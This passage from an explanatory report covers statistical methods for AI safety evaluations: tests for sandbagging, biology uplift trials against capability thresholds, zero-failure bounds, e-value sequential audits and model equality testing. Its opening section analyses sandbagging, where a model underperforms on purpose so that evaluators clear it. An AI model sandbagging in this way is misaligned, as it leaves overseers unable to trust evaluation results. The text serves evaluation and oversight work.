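with b high enough that a sandbagging agent would pass at most, say, 5% of the time. By a classic result of Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, no other test with the same false-positive rate has more power against this alternative.

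Dyer and colleagues simulated 10,000 series of scores for each type of agent. When the limit allowed up to 12% of the responses to be extremely dangerous, the test separated the two types almost perfectly. When it allowed only one such response in 50 tasks, the test became almost useless if the agent expected 100 free steps afterwards, because an agent that could lose that many free steps behaves almost as harmlessly as an incompetent one and gets similar scores.

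This likelihood-ratio test needs far more assumptions than a permutation test. The evaluator must specify what the agent wants, what it believes about the limit and the time after the test, and how probable each score is for each action. She also needs a complete model of incompetence, which nobody has for a real language model. The error rate is correct only for an agent that follows the assumed sandbagging strategy.

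A test that uses only a model's answers can't distinguish a strong model that is underperforming on purpose, or sandbagging, from an honest weak model whose answers have the same distribution. Suppose an evaluator widens the null hypothesis to include every possible form of sandbagging. A valid test at the 5% level then clears the strong model at most 5% of the time, so it also clears the honest weak model at most 5% of the time. If the null hypothesis is instead that the model is honest, the test catches the strong model at most 5% of the time. Distinguishing the two models requires other evidence, such as their internal activity or their scores after training.

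## Can a test show which side of a capability threshold a model is on?

Even if a model is not hiding any ability, its developer has to decide whether the ability it shows is dangerous. Many developers have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they require stronger safeguards. Anthropic describes one of its thresholds, CB-1, in the Claude Mythos 5.1 system card, the report published with the model. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. This threshold concerns uplift, which is how much access to a model improves what people can do.

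An evaluator who wants to show that a model adds ability can test the null hypothesis that access to the model makes no difference, and the shuffling tests suit this well. Failing to reject that hypothesis does not show that the model stays below a threshold, so showing that requires a different test.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published laboratory trial of uplift, from the research organization Active Site. The trial had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use language models and the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. Between June and August 2025, they spent eight weeks using harmless materials to do tasks that resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether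 a participant completed all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

An independent statistician assigned the participants using random numbers from a public source, at a time registered in advance, so the symmetry came from the design. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from. However, the two groups worked in separate spaces, so any difference between the spaces was confounded with the treatment, like the sugar in Fisher's imagined tea experiment.

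Four people in the model group completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Under the sharp null hypothesis, the same nine people would have succeeded whichever group they were in. Fisher's exact test therefore asks how often a random assignment would put at least four of those nine in the model group:

p = Σ from k = 4 to 9 of C(77, k) × C(76, 9 − k) / C(153, 9) = 0.759.

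(The assignment was done separately for morning and afternoon participants, so a strict randomization test would reshuffle within each session. This should make little difference here.)

If the internet group still had five completions, the model group would have needed 13 for a p-value below 0.05 (12 would have given 0.064, and 13 would have given 0.041). Thirteen out of 77 is 16.9%, more than two and a half times the internet group's rate.

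Hong and colleagues originally registered a z-test, which compares the difference between two proportions with a bell curve. Before learning who was in which group, they switched to Fisher's test because there were so few completions. With 12 completions in the model group, the z-test would have given a significant result (p = 0.038), but its stated error rate is only approximate with such small counts.

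The trial had little power because the tasks were harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. From the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the test had about 36% power if access to models doubled the odds of success and 73% if it tripled them.

Their estimate of the effect is just as uncertain. The risk ratio (the success rate with models divided by the rate without them) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. These results are compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

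### Cell culture and the people who stayed

The clearest sign of uplift came from cell culture, where 53 of 77 people in the model group (68.8%) and 42 of 76 in the internet group (55.3%) succeeded. The one-sided p-value was 0.059. Among participants who met the attendance rule, 51 of 64 in the model group and 40 of 64 in the internet group succeeded, and the p-value fell to 0.025.

The second p-value is weaker evidence than it seems. Random assignment made the two full groups comparable, but attendance was recorded afterwards, and access to a model may affect who keeps coming. Suppose each group has 100 people, 50 of whom would succeed with or without a model. Everyone in the internet group stays, but in the model group, 20 of the 50 people who would fail get frustrated by bad advice and leave. The success rates among those who stay are then 50% and 62.5%, even though access to the model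 helped nobody.

The test on attendees is still valid for the broader null hypothesis that access changed neither attendance nor success. But rejecting that hypothesis does not show which of the two changed. The attendance rule also included people who had finished all five tasks early, so success could qualify someone for the analysis.

There is no obvious sign that this happened in the trial. The rule excluded 13 people from the model group and 12 from the internet group, and two of the excluded people in each group had succeeded at cell culture. But the people excluded from the two groups could still have differed in other ways. Hong and colleagues tested cell culture and three other tasks separately. They didn't correct for the number of tests, because they considered each task a distinct skill. Dividing the 5% error rate equally among the four tests would require a p-value of 0.0125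 or less, and neither result meets that standard.

Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts with assumptions about plausible effects and updates them with the data. It estimates that access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The interval for the core tasks also ends at 2.62, by coincidence.) The model also gives an 85.5% probability that access helps at all, which a p-value can't provide. But the result depends on the starting assumptions and on how the model relates the tasks to one another, and Hong and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance.

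The model group was also ahead at 21 of the tasks' 22 steps. The steps aren't independent, because they involve the same people and anyone who never starts a task also misses all its later steps. The result is therefore not the overwhelming evidence it would be if they were independent. A modest benefit seems more likely than none, but the trial doesn't establish one at a known error rate.

### Newer models and later trials

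The models in this trial are now old. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and got GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. The results came out in February 2026. In a post for the evaluation organization METR (2026), one of the trial's co-authors notes that developers often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and recommends running such trials about twice a year to check the faster benchmark tests. That schedule makes sense only if a developer can still tighten safeguards after release, which isn't possible once people have downloaded a model's weights.

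There is some evidence that a new trial would find more uplift. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* In the original records, 56 people in the model group appeared to have ordered the right materials for molecular cloning, but many had also ordered wrong ones, and only 29 used a workable combination of materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded. Bad advice from the models was therefore an important obstacle alongside poor manual skills, and Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. But we can't conclude that 41% of all novices would succeed with better advice, because the 29 may have been more skilled than the rest.

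Uplift is much clearer on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models in this study also date from 2025. Ten of the 57 participants alternated between the two conditions in a fixed pattern, so a shuffling test would have to assume a symmetry for them that the design did not create. But the order of tasks is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

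Anthropic reports a trial with a newer model in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 biologists with access to Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures and did significantly better than six who had only the internet. Biologists who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. But Anthropic cautions that trial conditions may account for some of the differences between groups. The trial also tested only written protocols, which people may still fail to carry out in a laboratory.

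### Making dangerous uplift the null hypothesis

If a non-significant result counted as proof of safety, a developer could pass by running a tiny trial. With two people in each group, the smallest possible p-value in Fisher's test is 1/6, so the trial could never detect uplift, however large.

Drug companies use a non-inferiority test to show that a cheaper drug is not much worse than an existing one. This test is a one-sided relative of the equivalence test that Patra and Jha recommend, and its null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse by at least some margin. Before an uplift trial, the evaluator chooses a margin D, the smallest unacceptable uplift, and clears the model only if the test rejects the hypothesis that the uplift is D or more. With this test, a small trial no longer helps the developer, because a test with little power will rarely clear any model.

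Fisher's test can be adapted for this purpose. Let θ be the factor by which access multiplies the odds of success, that is, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Given that nine people succeeded in total, the probability that k of them are in the model group is proportional to

C(77, k) × C(76, 9 − k) × θ^k.

With θ = 1, this is the distribution behind the original p-value of 0.759. For the reversed hypothesis, the evaluator sets θ to the margin and adds up the probabilities for k = 0 to 4, because low numbers are now the evidence against the hypothesis. The Active Site data give these p-values:

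| Null hypothesis: access multiplies the odds by at least | p-value |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.146 |
| 3 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 0.021 |
| 7 | 0.003 |

So the trial is evidence against a fourfold increase in the odds but can't rule out a doubling. Random assignment alone doesn't justify this calculation, because the hypothesis that the odds at least double doesn't specify what each participant would have done in the other group. The test therefore also treats the participants as independent draws from a population.

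The choice of D is a judgment about how much risk is acceptable. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, offers one possible basis. The forecasters it surveyed predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. If the success rate without models is 6.6%, a fivefold increase raises it to 33%, which multiplies the odds of success by about seven. The trial easily rejects an uplift that large, but a regulator who thinks even a doubling of the odds of success is too much could not clear these models on the same data. The margin has to be fixed in advance, because anyone who picks it after seeing the results can choose one that the model passes.

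Ruling out a small increase requires a large trial. Suppose 6.6% of people complete the tasks with or without a model, and the evaluator wants 80% power to rule out an increase of 5 percentage points. The usual large-sample formula gives about 305 people per group, four times as many as Active Site had. Halving the margin to 2.5 points would quadruple that number. The METR post says the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, but that most of the cost was fixed and finding skilled staff is a bigger obstacle than money.

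### What zero failures can rule out

Most evaluations have no human participants. The evaluator gives the model n prompts or tasks and counts how often it does something dangerous. If that never happens, she can put an upper limit on the rate.

Suppose the true rate is p and the trials are independent. The probability of seeing no dangerous result is then (1 − p)^n. She can reject any rate for which this is 5% or less, and the lowest such rate solves

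(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/n, an approximation that statisticians call the rule of three. The exact formula gives these limits:

| Trials without a dangerous result | 95% upper limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% |

This test also has a reversed null hypothesis. To rule out a rate of 1%, an evaluator needs 299 trials with no dangerous results, or 473 if she plans to allow one.

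The limit relies on random sampling, not on shuffling. The evaluator must draw each prompt independently from a defined population, and the limit applies only to that population. A benchmark of 520 hand-written prompts is not a random sample from any particular population. Variants of the same prompt provide less information than the same number of independent draws.

### When a clean result stops being informative

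An upper limit may be correct and still change nobody's mind. Kaur measures how much a clean result should shift the odds between two hypotheses, one that the harm rate is p and another that it is only half as high. The probability of n clean trials is (1 − p)^n under the first hypothesis and (1 − p/2)^n under the second. The clean result therefore shifts the odds toward the lower rate by the factor

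[(1 − p/2)/(1 − p)]^n.

| Higher rate, p | Factor after 520 clean trials | Factor after 100,000 clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | overwhelming |
| 0.1% | 1.3 | overwhelming |
| 0.01% | 1.03 | about 150 |
| 0.001% | 1.003 | 1.6 |

Kaur defines a result's evidential ceiling as the largest shift in the odds it can produce within a given budget. If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 trials and wants a clean result to shift the odds by at least a factor of two, the rate p must be at least about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular kind of weapons assistance is rarer than that, since nobody has good estimates of the rates.

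The boundary depends on the choices behind it, and would be ten times lower with a budget of a million trials. It also applies to distinguishing a rate from half that rate. A run of 100,000 trials with no dangerous answers still shows that the rate is below about 3 in 100,000. That could be enough for a mild harm, but it would allow up to 30 dangerous answers in a million similar requests.

Kaur derives the required factor from the relative harm of the two possible mistakes. If a regulator considers both rates equally likely at first, and wrongly releasing the model would be 100 times as harmful as delaying it unnecessarily, a clean result has to shift the odds by a factor of 100. This takes 915 prompts for a rate of 1% and 92,097 for a rate of 0.01%.

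All these numbers assume approximately independent trials with the same harm rate and a fixed rule for what counts as harmful. A stricter rule counts more responses as harmful, which raises the rate and makes it easier to test. The calculation also covers only the prompts the evaluator used. If a model is dangerous only in response to an unusual kind of request that is not among them, even a million clean results would not reveal the danger.

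A skilled attack can provide more evidence than a long list of prompts. Suppose a team of experts gets dangerous help from 90% of models that can give it and appears to get it from 10% of models that can't. One failed attack shifts the odds toward "incapable" by a factor of (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9) = 9. Kaur calculates that a fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean results to match this at a rate of 0.1%. The whole attack counts as one trial, however many questions the team asks, because each question depends on the earlier answers.

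To learn the 90% figure, the team has to try its method many times on a positive control, a model known to have the capability. If the method succeeds in 10 out of 10 independent attempts, the same formula as before gives a lower limit of only 0.05^(1/10), or 74%. Showing that the method works at least 95% of the time takes 59 successes in a row. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their methods succeed on them.

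### From a task score to a threshold

A limit on a task score shows which side of a threshold the model is on only if the tasks represent the danger that the threshold describes. Suppose an evaluator lists 10,000 tasks that people might need help with, draws 299 at random and finds that the model can't do any of them. She can then conclude, with a 5% error rate, that it can do fewer than 1% of the tasks on the list. But the CB-1 threshold concerns whether people can complete a whole sequence of steps, and help with a single task in the remaining 1% might remove the main obstacle.

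High scores are just as hard to interpret. In the Active Site trial, 69% of the model group succeeded at cell culture, but only 5% completed all three core tasks. According to the METR post, o3, one of the models available in that trial, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on a written test about problems in their own specialties. Many experts and forecasters therefore expected more uplift than the trial found.

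The evaluator also has to get the model's best performance, which researchers call full elicitation. A trial measures what its participants can do with a model, and they may be slow to learn how to use it. Two fifths of the model group in the Active Site trial never uploaded an image, although the models could have helped diagnose problems from photographs. In the computer-based study by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using them.

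If participants elicit a model's abilities poorly and still do significantly better than the control group, the finding that the model adds ability stands. But a finding that uplift is below D applies only to people who use the model as poorly as they did, since someone with more practice or better software might get more out of it. To extend the claim to the model itself, an evaluator has to argue separately that nobody could do much better, and a small p-value can't support that argument.

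### How developers decide

Developers' published frameworks rarely contain a number that could serve as D. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every developer scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. An error rate for a threshold decision makes no sense until the threshold is defined precisely enough that the decision could be wrong. Some developers have since revised their frameworks.

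Published results are often just as vague. According to Vishwarupe and colleagues, developers who report that testers found no uplift above a threshold almost never publish the test protocol or their reasons for choosing that threshold. Kaur found only one result, across nine public disclosures about leading models, that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials. Without both numbers, readers can't calculate the upper limit themselves.

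Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview is more specific than most because it sets numerical cut-offs for "notable" capability, though it gives no error rates for them. For the virus protocol, the cut-off is an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures, and the assisted biologists averaged 4.3. For one set of long virology tasks, the cut-off is a score of 0.80. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, which puts them on opposite sides. If these scores came from 100 independent tasks marked right or wrong, each would have a standard error of about 0.04, and the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

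Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to plan a biological catastrophe. Anthropic would have considered the result a notable capability if even one plan had been both substantially improved by the model and credibly executable. No plan met both criteria. If the ten were a random sample of such biologists, the 95% upper limit on the share who could produce such a plan is 26%. If the true share were 10%, a trial of this size would find no such plan 35% of the time. That seems far too often to miss a 10% success rate when the harm is catastrophic. However, Anthropic also considered expert reviews and automated tests.

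The decisions rest on expert judgment. In the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic writes that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model has reached CB-1, so it treats the model as if it had and applies the corresponding safeguards. Like a reversed null hypothesis, this places the burden of proof on showing that the model is below the threshold, but it involves no calculation.

Anthropic also has a higher threshold, CB-2, for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach this level because the model has few original ideas, shows poor strategic judgment and makes mistakes that only experts catch. For the earlier Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had called the same decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". These reasons may be good, but an outsider can't learn from them how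 often this kind of judgment would clear a model that had crossed the threshold.

An overall decision usually combines several claims, which makes it harder to say how confident anyone should be in it. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines part of an argument that a model can't help with cyberattacks. That part has seven components, which must all be true. Being 95% confident in the conclusion would require about 99.3% confidence in each component, assuming they are independent. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers can be that confident about uncertain future events.

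The error rates of significance tests combine differently from degrees of belief. Suppose a developer tests seven claims, each against the null hypothesis that the model is unsafe in that respect, and releases the model only if all seven tests reject at the 5% level. If the model is unsafe in even one respect, the test of that claim will wrongly reject at most 5% of the time, so the developer will wrongly release the model at most 5% of the time. But if each test has 80% power and the tests are independent, a model that is safe in all seven respects will pass all of them only 21% of the time. Raising that to 80% would require about 97% power in each test.

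## Does the guarantee survive when evaluators adapt their tests to the results?

The error rates so far assume that the evaluator chose the test, the cases and the stopping point before seeing any results. But safety testers usually look at early answers, try more questions where the model seems weak, and stop when they are convinced or out of time. An ordinary p-value then loses its guarantee. Another measure of evidence, the e-value, can keep it if the tester follows some rules.

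### Looking early and choosing late

Suppose two models are equally good and an evaluator compares their average scores with a two-sided test at the 5% level. If she collects the data in five equal batches and tests all the data so far after each one, she will get at least one significant result about 14% of the time. With ten batches, this rises to about 19%. Ramdas and Wang (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, explain that with typical tests, such as the t-test, someone who keeps adding data and retesting is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually. Permutation tests have the same problem, because a permutation p-value is valid only for a number of observations that doesn't depend on the data, as van Meer and Koning (2025) point out in *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests*.

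Choosing the statistic after seeing the results causes a similar problem. A shuffling test is exact for any statistic, provided the evaluator doesn't choose it because of how the data turned out. If she sees which model is ahead and then runs a one-sided test in its favor, her false-positive rate is 10% instead of 5%. She can fix this by repeating her search within every shuffle. If she considered 20 statistics, she puts them on a common scale, computes all 20 for the real data and for each shuffled copy, and keeps the largest each time. This maximum is a single statistic, computed the same way for the real data and the copies, so the test is exact again.

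Language models give researchers more ways to search for a significant result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) examines studies in which a model labels the data, where a researcher can change the result by changing the model's configuration, such as its prompt. This changes the data themselves, and the risk is additional to that of ordinary p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one is significant. Repeating the search within each shuffle corrects for it only if the researcher has kept the labels from every configuration she tried.

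### Many tests at once

*Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) notes that an evaluator who runs ten independent tests at the 5% level, all of true null hypotheses, has a 40% chance of at least one false positive (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% equally among the tests. It limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, however the tests depend on one another. But it reduces each test's power, so a typical one-sided test with 80% power at the 5% level has only about 46% at the 0.5% level used for ten tests.

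A less strict approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the rejected hypotheses. The standard method, by Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th smallest of n with k × 0.05/n. It finds the largest k that meets this condition and rejects the k hypotheses with the smallest p-values. Say an evaluator tests whether a new model is worse than its predecessor in ten categories of harmful requests:

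| k | p-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.005 | 0.025 |

The other five p-values are all above 0.1. Bonferroni flags two categories and Benjamini-Hochberg flags four. If the tests are independent, false alarms make up at most 5% of the categories Benjamini-Hochberg flags, on average. That is good enough for deciding where to look next. Bonferroni is the better choice for a public accusation against a developer, where one false positive does real damage. With either method, the evaluator has to count the tests she ran and didn't report.

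### Evidence as winnings

An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose expected value is at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. Patra and Jha describe it as the winnings of someone who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. If she starts with $1 and ends up with $20, either she was lucky or the hypothesis is false, so large e-values are evidence against the hypothesis.

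Rejecting the null hypothesis when E is at least 1/a gives a false-positive rate of at most a. The proof, an application of Markov's inequality, takes one line. E is never negative, and it is at least 1/a whenever the test rejects, so

1 ≥ expected value of E ≥ (1/a) × P(E ≥ 1/a), and therefore P(E ≥ 1/a) ≤ a.

For a 5% level, the threshold is 20.

An e-process is a sequence of e-values, updated as data come in, whose expected value is still at most 1 at whatever moment the bettor decides to stop. Her decision may depend on everything she has seen, but not on the future. Ville's inequality says that, when the null hypothesis is true,

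P(the e-process ever reaches 1/a) ≤ a.

This is because if she stops the first time she has 1/a dollars, her winnings at that moment are an e-value, so Markov's inequality applies. Van Meer and Koning write that the odds of *ever* doubling your money in a sequence of fair bets are "no more than 50/50". An evaluator can therefore check the evidence after every case and stop as soon as it reaches 20.

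E-values are also easy to combine. Ramdas and Wang describe a second team that runs a follow-up because the first team's results looked promising. If the first team got an e-value of 8 and the second gets 3 on new data, they can be multiplied for a combined e-value of 24. The average of several e-values is an e-value too, even if the tests depend on one another. Averaging would help in cases like the contamination audit, where the p-values for the 43 MMLU files were not independent.

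Betting can also test exchangeability. Van Meer and Koning rank each new observation among the earlier ones. If the observations are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, whatever the earlier ranks were, so an analyst can bet at fair odds that the next observation will rank high. Analysts can use the same idea to monitor a deployed model for changes in behavior.

### Testing a claim of 90% accuracy

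Suppose a developer claims that a model answers at least 90% of some class of questions correctly, and an auditor suspects that the real figure is about 70%. She draws questions at random and multiplies her evidence after each answer by the ratio of its probability under 70% accuracy to its probability under 90%:

- after a failure, by 0.3/0.1 = 3
- after a success, by 0.7/0.9 = 7/9

If the accuracy is exactly 90%, the expected factor is 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the accuracy is 95%, the expected factor is 0.89, so she loses money on average. The running product is therefore an e-process for the whole claim of "at least 90%".

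Three failures in a row give 3³ = 27, which is above the threshold of 20, so she can reject the claim after three questions. She can also reject it after four failures and five successes, which give 3⁴ × (7/9)⁵, or about 23. One more success would reduce this to about 18, below the threshold.

*Bayes, E-values, and Testing* (Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi, 2026) shows that the expected number of observations needed to reach the threshold is roughly the logarithm of the threshold divided by the average growth of the log-evidence per observation. If the true accuracy is 70%, the average growth is 0.3 × ln 3 + 0.7 × ln(7/9) = 0.154, so reaching a threshold of 20 takes about ln 20/0.154, or roughly 20 questions.

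A badly chosen bet can fail to expose a false claim. With the bet on 70%, the evidence grows in the long run only if the accuracy is below about 81%. If the accuracy is 85%, the evidence tends to shrink toward zero. The auditor may change her bet as she learns, provided she fixes it before seeing the next answer. After a run of wrong answers she might bet on 50%, which changes the factors to 5 for a wrong answer and 5/9 for a right one. If the accuracy is 90%, the expected factor is still 1.

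### An audit that searches for weak spots

A model can be 90% accurate overall and still do badly on some subgroups of questions. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, study auditors who search for such a subgroup and choose where to look next based on the results so far. They define two null hypotheses. The *model's null* is that every subgroup above a minimum size has an average score at or above some threshold. The *auditor's null* is that the auditor's strategy will settle on subgroups below the threshold within a budget of m cases and stay with them.

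The audit tests two null hypotheses, each with its own e-process, and ends when either e-process reaches 20. Rejecting the model's null means that the auditor has found a weak subgroup, and rejecting the auditor's null means that the model has passed this particular audit. At most one of the nulls can be true, so no Bonferroni correction is necessary.

However, both hypotheses can be false if a weak subgroup exists and the auditor's strategy misses it. Zhou and colleagues prove that the hypotheses become exact opposites only as the budget grows without limit, and only if the strategy is certain to eventually settle on weak subgroups whenever one exists. They also prove that no valid test of the auditor's null can have useful power before case m, because a strategy that has found nothing so far might still succeed by then. Even after case m, passing is a weaker result than it sounds, because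 the auditor's null is false if her strategy picks a single adequate subgroup after that case, even if it picks weak ones most of the time.

The method was tested on 448 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark, with simulated right and wrong answers. The threshold was 85%, subgroups had to contain at least 5% of the questions, and in some simulations the model was weak in chemistry. An auditor that used each answer to choose which questions to try next found the weakness much more often than auditors that sampled evenly across fields or fixed their strategy in advance. The fixed strategies often passed models that had the weakness. No auditor reported a weak subgroup when there was none.

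Some audits needed only 15 to 25 observations to confirm a weakness, but the auditor already knew where it was. An auditor who has to search for the weakness will usually need more.

The real data came from a language model that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human experts had annotated 81 notes in 28 categories. The model's output matched their annotations 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in the worst category, and 11 categories fell below the threshold of 83%. The learning auditor concentrated on the weak categories without advance information about which they were, and the most flexible form of betting needed the fewest cases. This form adjusts the bets to the results and spreads the starting money over many possible starting times, so losses early in the search do less harm.

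Formally, any collection of inputs counts as a subgroup if it is large enough. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to the same question and gets 2% of all questions wrong. Those questions plus another 3% that it gets right form a subgroup of 5% with an accuracy of 60%, so the null hypothesis for this model is false, although the questions may have nothing in common. The hypothesis is more useful if it covers only subgroups that someone can describe without knowing the model's answers, such as chemistry questions.

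### Why hand-picked prompts don't count

The auditor may choose any subgroup for any reason, but she must then draw the next case from it at random. Suppose a model answers 95% of chemistry questions correctly and always fails on the other 5%, which use an unusual notation. An auditor who has noticed this picks three such questions, gets three failures and an e-value of 27, and rejects the true claim that the model is at least 90% accurate in chemistry. Her bets weren't fair, because she chose questions she expected the model to fail. If she had drawn the questions at random, three failures in a row would have had a probability of 1 in 8,000.

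The simulations could not have revealed this problem because, in the version without a weak subgroup, the model had at least an 85% chance of answering each question correctly. Even an auditor who picked questions by hand would have faced fair odds.

Hand-picked failures are still useful. One dangerous answer proves, without any statistics, that the model can give dangerous answers, but it doesn't show how often the model does so. When an auditor writes her own prompts or has a model generate them, Zhou and colleagues recommend describing the result as a finding about that source of prompts. A weak subgroup found this way may fall below the minimum size in actual use.

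Testers can run some kinds of task more often than users request them and still correct for the difference. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) ask when a developer has tested an AI agent enough. Their method puts an upper limit on the probability that the next session will show a new *kind* of failure. This probability can only fall as testers discover more kinds, so past sessions remain informative. If testers draw database tasks four times as often as users request them, a new failure on those tasks is given a weight of one quarter. Testers must know these ratios, and no task may be too rare in the test compared with actual use.

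In an experiment with real coding-agent sessions, bringing the upper limit below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Confirming one suspected weakness in 20 cases is far easier than showing that few unknown weaknesses remain.

### What flexibility costs

A test that allows the evaluator to stop at any time has less power than a fixed-size test with the same maximum number of cases. For the claim of 90% accuracy, the best fixed-size test with 25 questions rejects if there are six or more failures. The bet on 70%, stopped after 25 questions at the latest, compares with it as follows:

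| | Fixed-size test | Betting test |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate if accuracy is 90% | 3.3% | 2.4% |
| Power if accuracy is 70% | 81% | 71% |
| Average number of questions if accuracy is 70% | 25 | 16.5 |

The betting test's false-positive rate is well below 5%. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives three sources of this gap when testing ends at a fixed point. First, some runs end with money left but never reach the threshold. Second, the bets may be worse than fair, as they are when the true accuracy is above 90%. Third, the money can overshoot the threshold of 20, as when three failures in a row bring it to 27.

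Sequential testing looks better by comparison if the evaluator can continue as long as necessary. Ramdas and Wang test whether a coin is fair or comes up heads 60% of the time, with a target of 5% for both kinds of error. The best fixed-size test takes 280 tosses. A sequential test that stops when the evidence reaches 20 or falls to 1/20 takes about 139 on average, but a single run can take more than 280. If the coin actually comes up heads 55% of the time, the average rises to about 235.

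Choosing questions adaptively doesn't always help either. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) estimates a model's average accuracy on a fixed benchmark and uses earlier models' results to choose the questions. On some datasets, picking questions uniformly at random worked better than the paper's more elaborate rules.

### Committing to a plan instead

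An evaluator who doesn't need the flexibility can preregister by publicly recording the hypothesis, the number of cases and the analysis before collecting the data. She can then use an ordinary exact test with its full power, and readers can check that she didn't choose the statistic or the stopping point afterwards. If the plan contains ten tests, she still has to correct for multiple testing across all ten.

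Preregistration also fixes how evaluators will interpret the result. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological dangers, asks developers to say which results would have changed their conclusion. For full credit, they must also say whether they registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

A preregistration is less convincing when the model is already available. According to *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), a researcher can run and revise an analysis on a released model as often as she likes, then register the version that worked. The paper proposes registering the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet. An outside evaluator gets similar protection by registering before the developer gives her access. The developer's own staff can query the model throughout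 its development, so their registration proves less. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested and whether they planned their robustness checks or added them later.

An evaluator can also combine the two approaches by registering the hypothesis, the rule for drawing cases and the rule for placing bets, and leaving only the stopping time open.

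## Can a test show that the model in use is the one that was evaluated?

Even a carefully registered evaluation describes only the model the evaluator tested. Most people use a model through an API, a service that takes prompts and returns answers, and they can't see which model produces them. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) lists several ways the served model may differ from the original. The provider may quantize it, storing its weights with fewer digits to save money. It may also watermark the outputs, train the model further or replace it, possibly without telling anyone.

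An update unrelated to safety can undo a safety result. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) trained copies of Llama 3 8B on five sets of ordinary tasks, and the average toxicity of the answers rose. The most toxic copy, which was trained to describe code, detect stereotypes and alter sentences, was more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less.

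### Comparing two samples of text

Gao and colleagues test the null hypothesis that an API and a reference model give the same distribution of completions. The auditor sends both the same set of prompts and measures how far apart the two samples are with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For a single prompt,

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 E[k(y, z)],

where y and y′ are two independent completions from the reference, z and z′ are two from the API, and k measures how similar two texts are. The MMD is therefore the average similarity within each source, added together, minus twice the similarity between the sources. The auditor averages it over the prompts.

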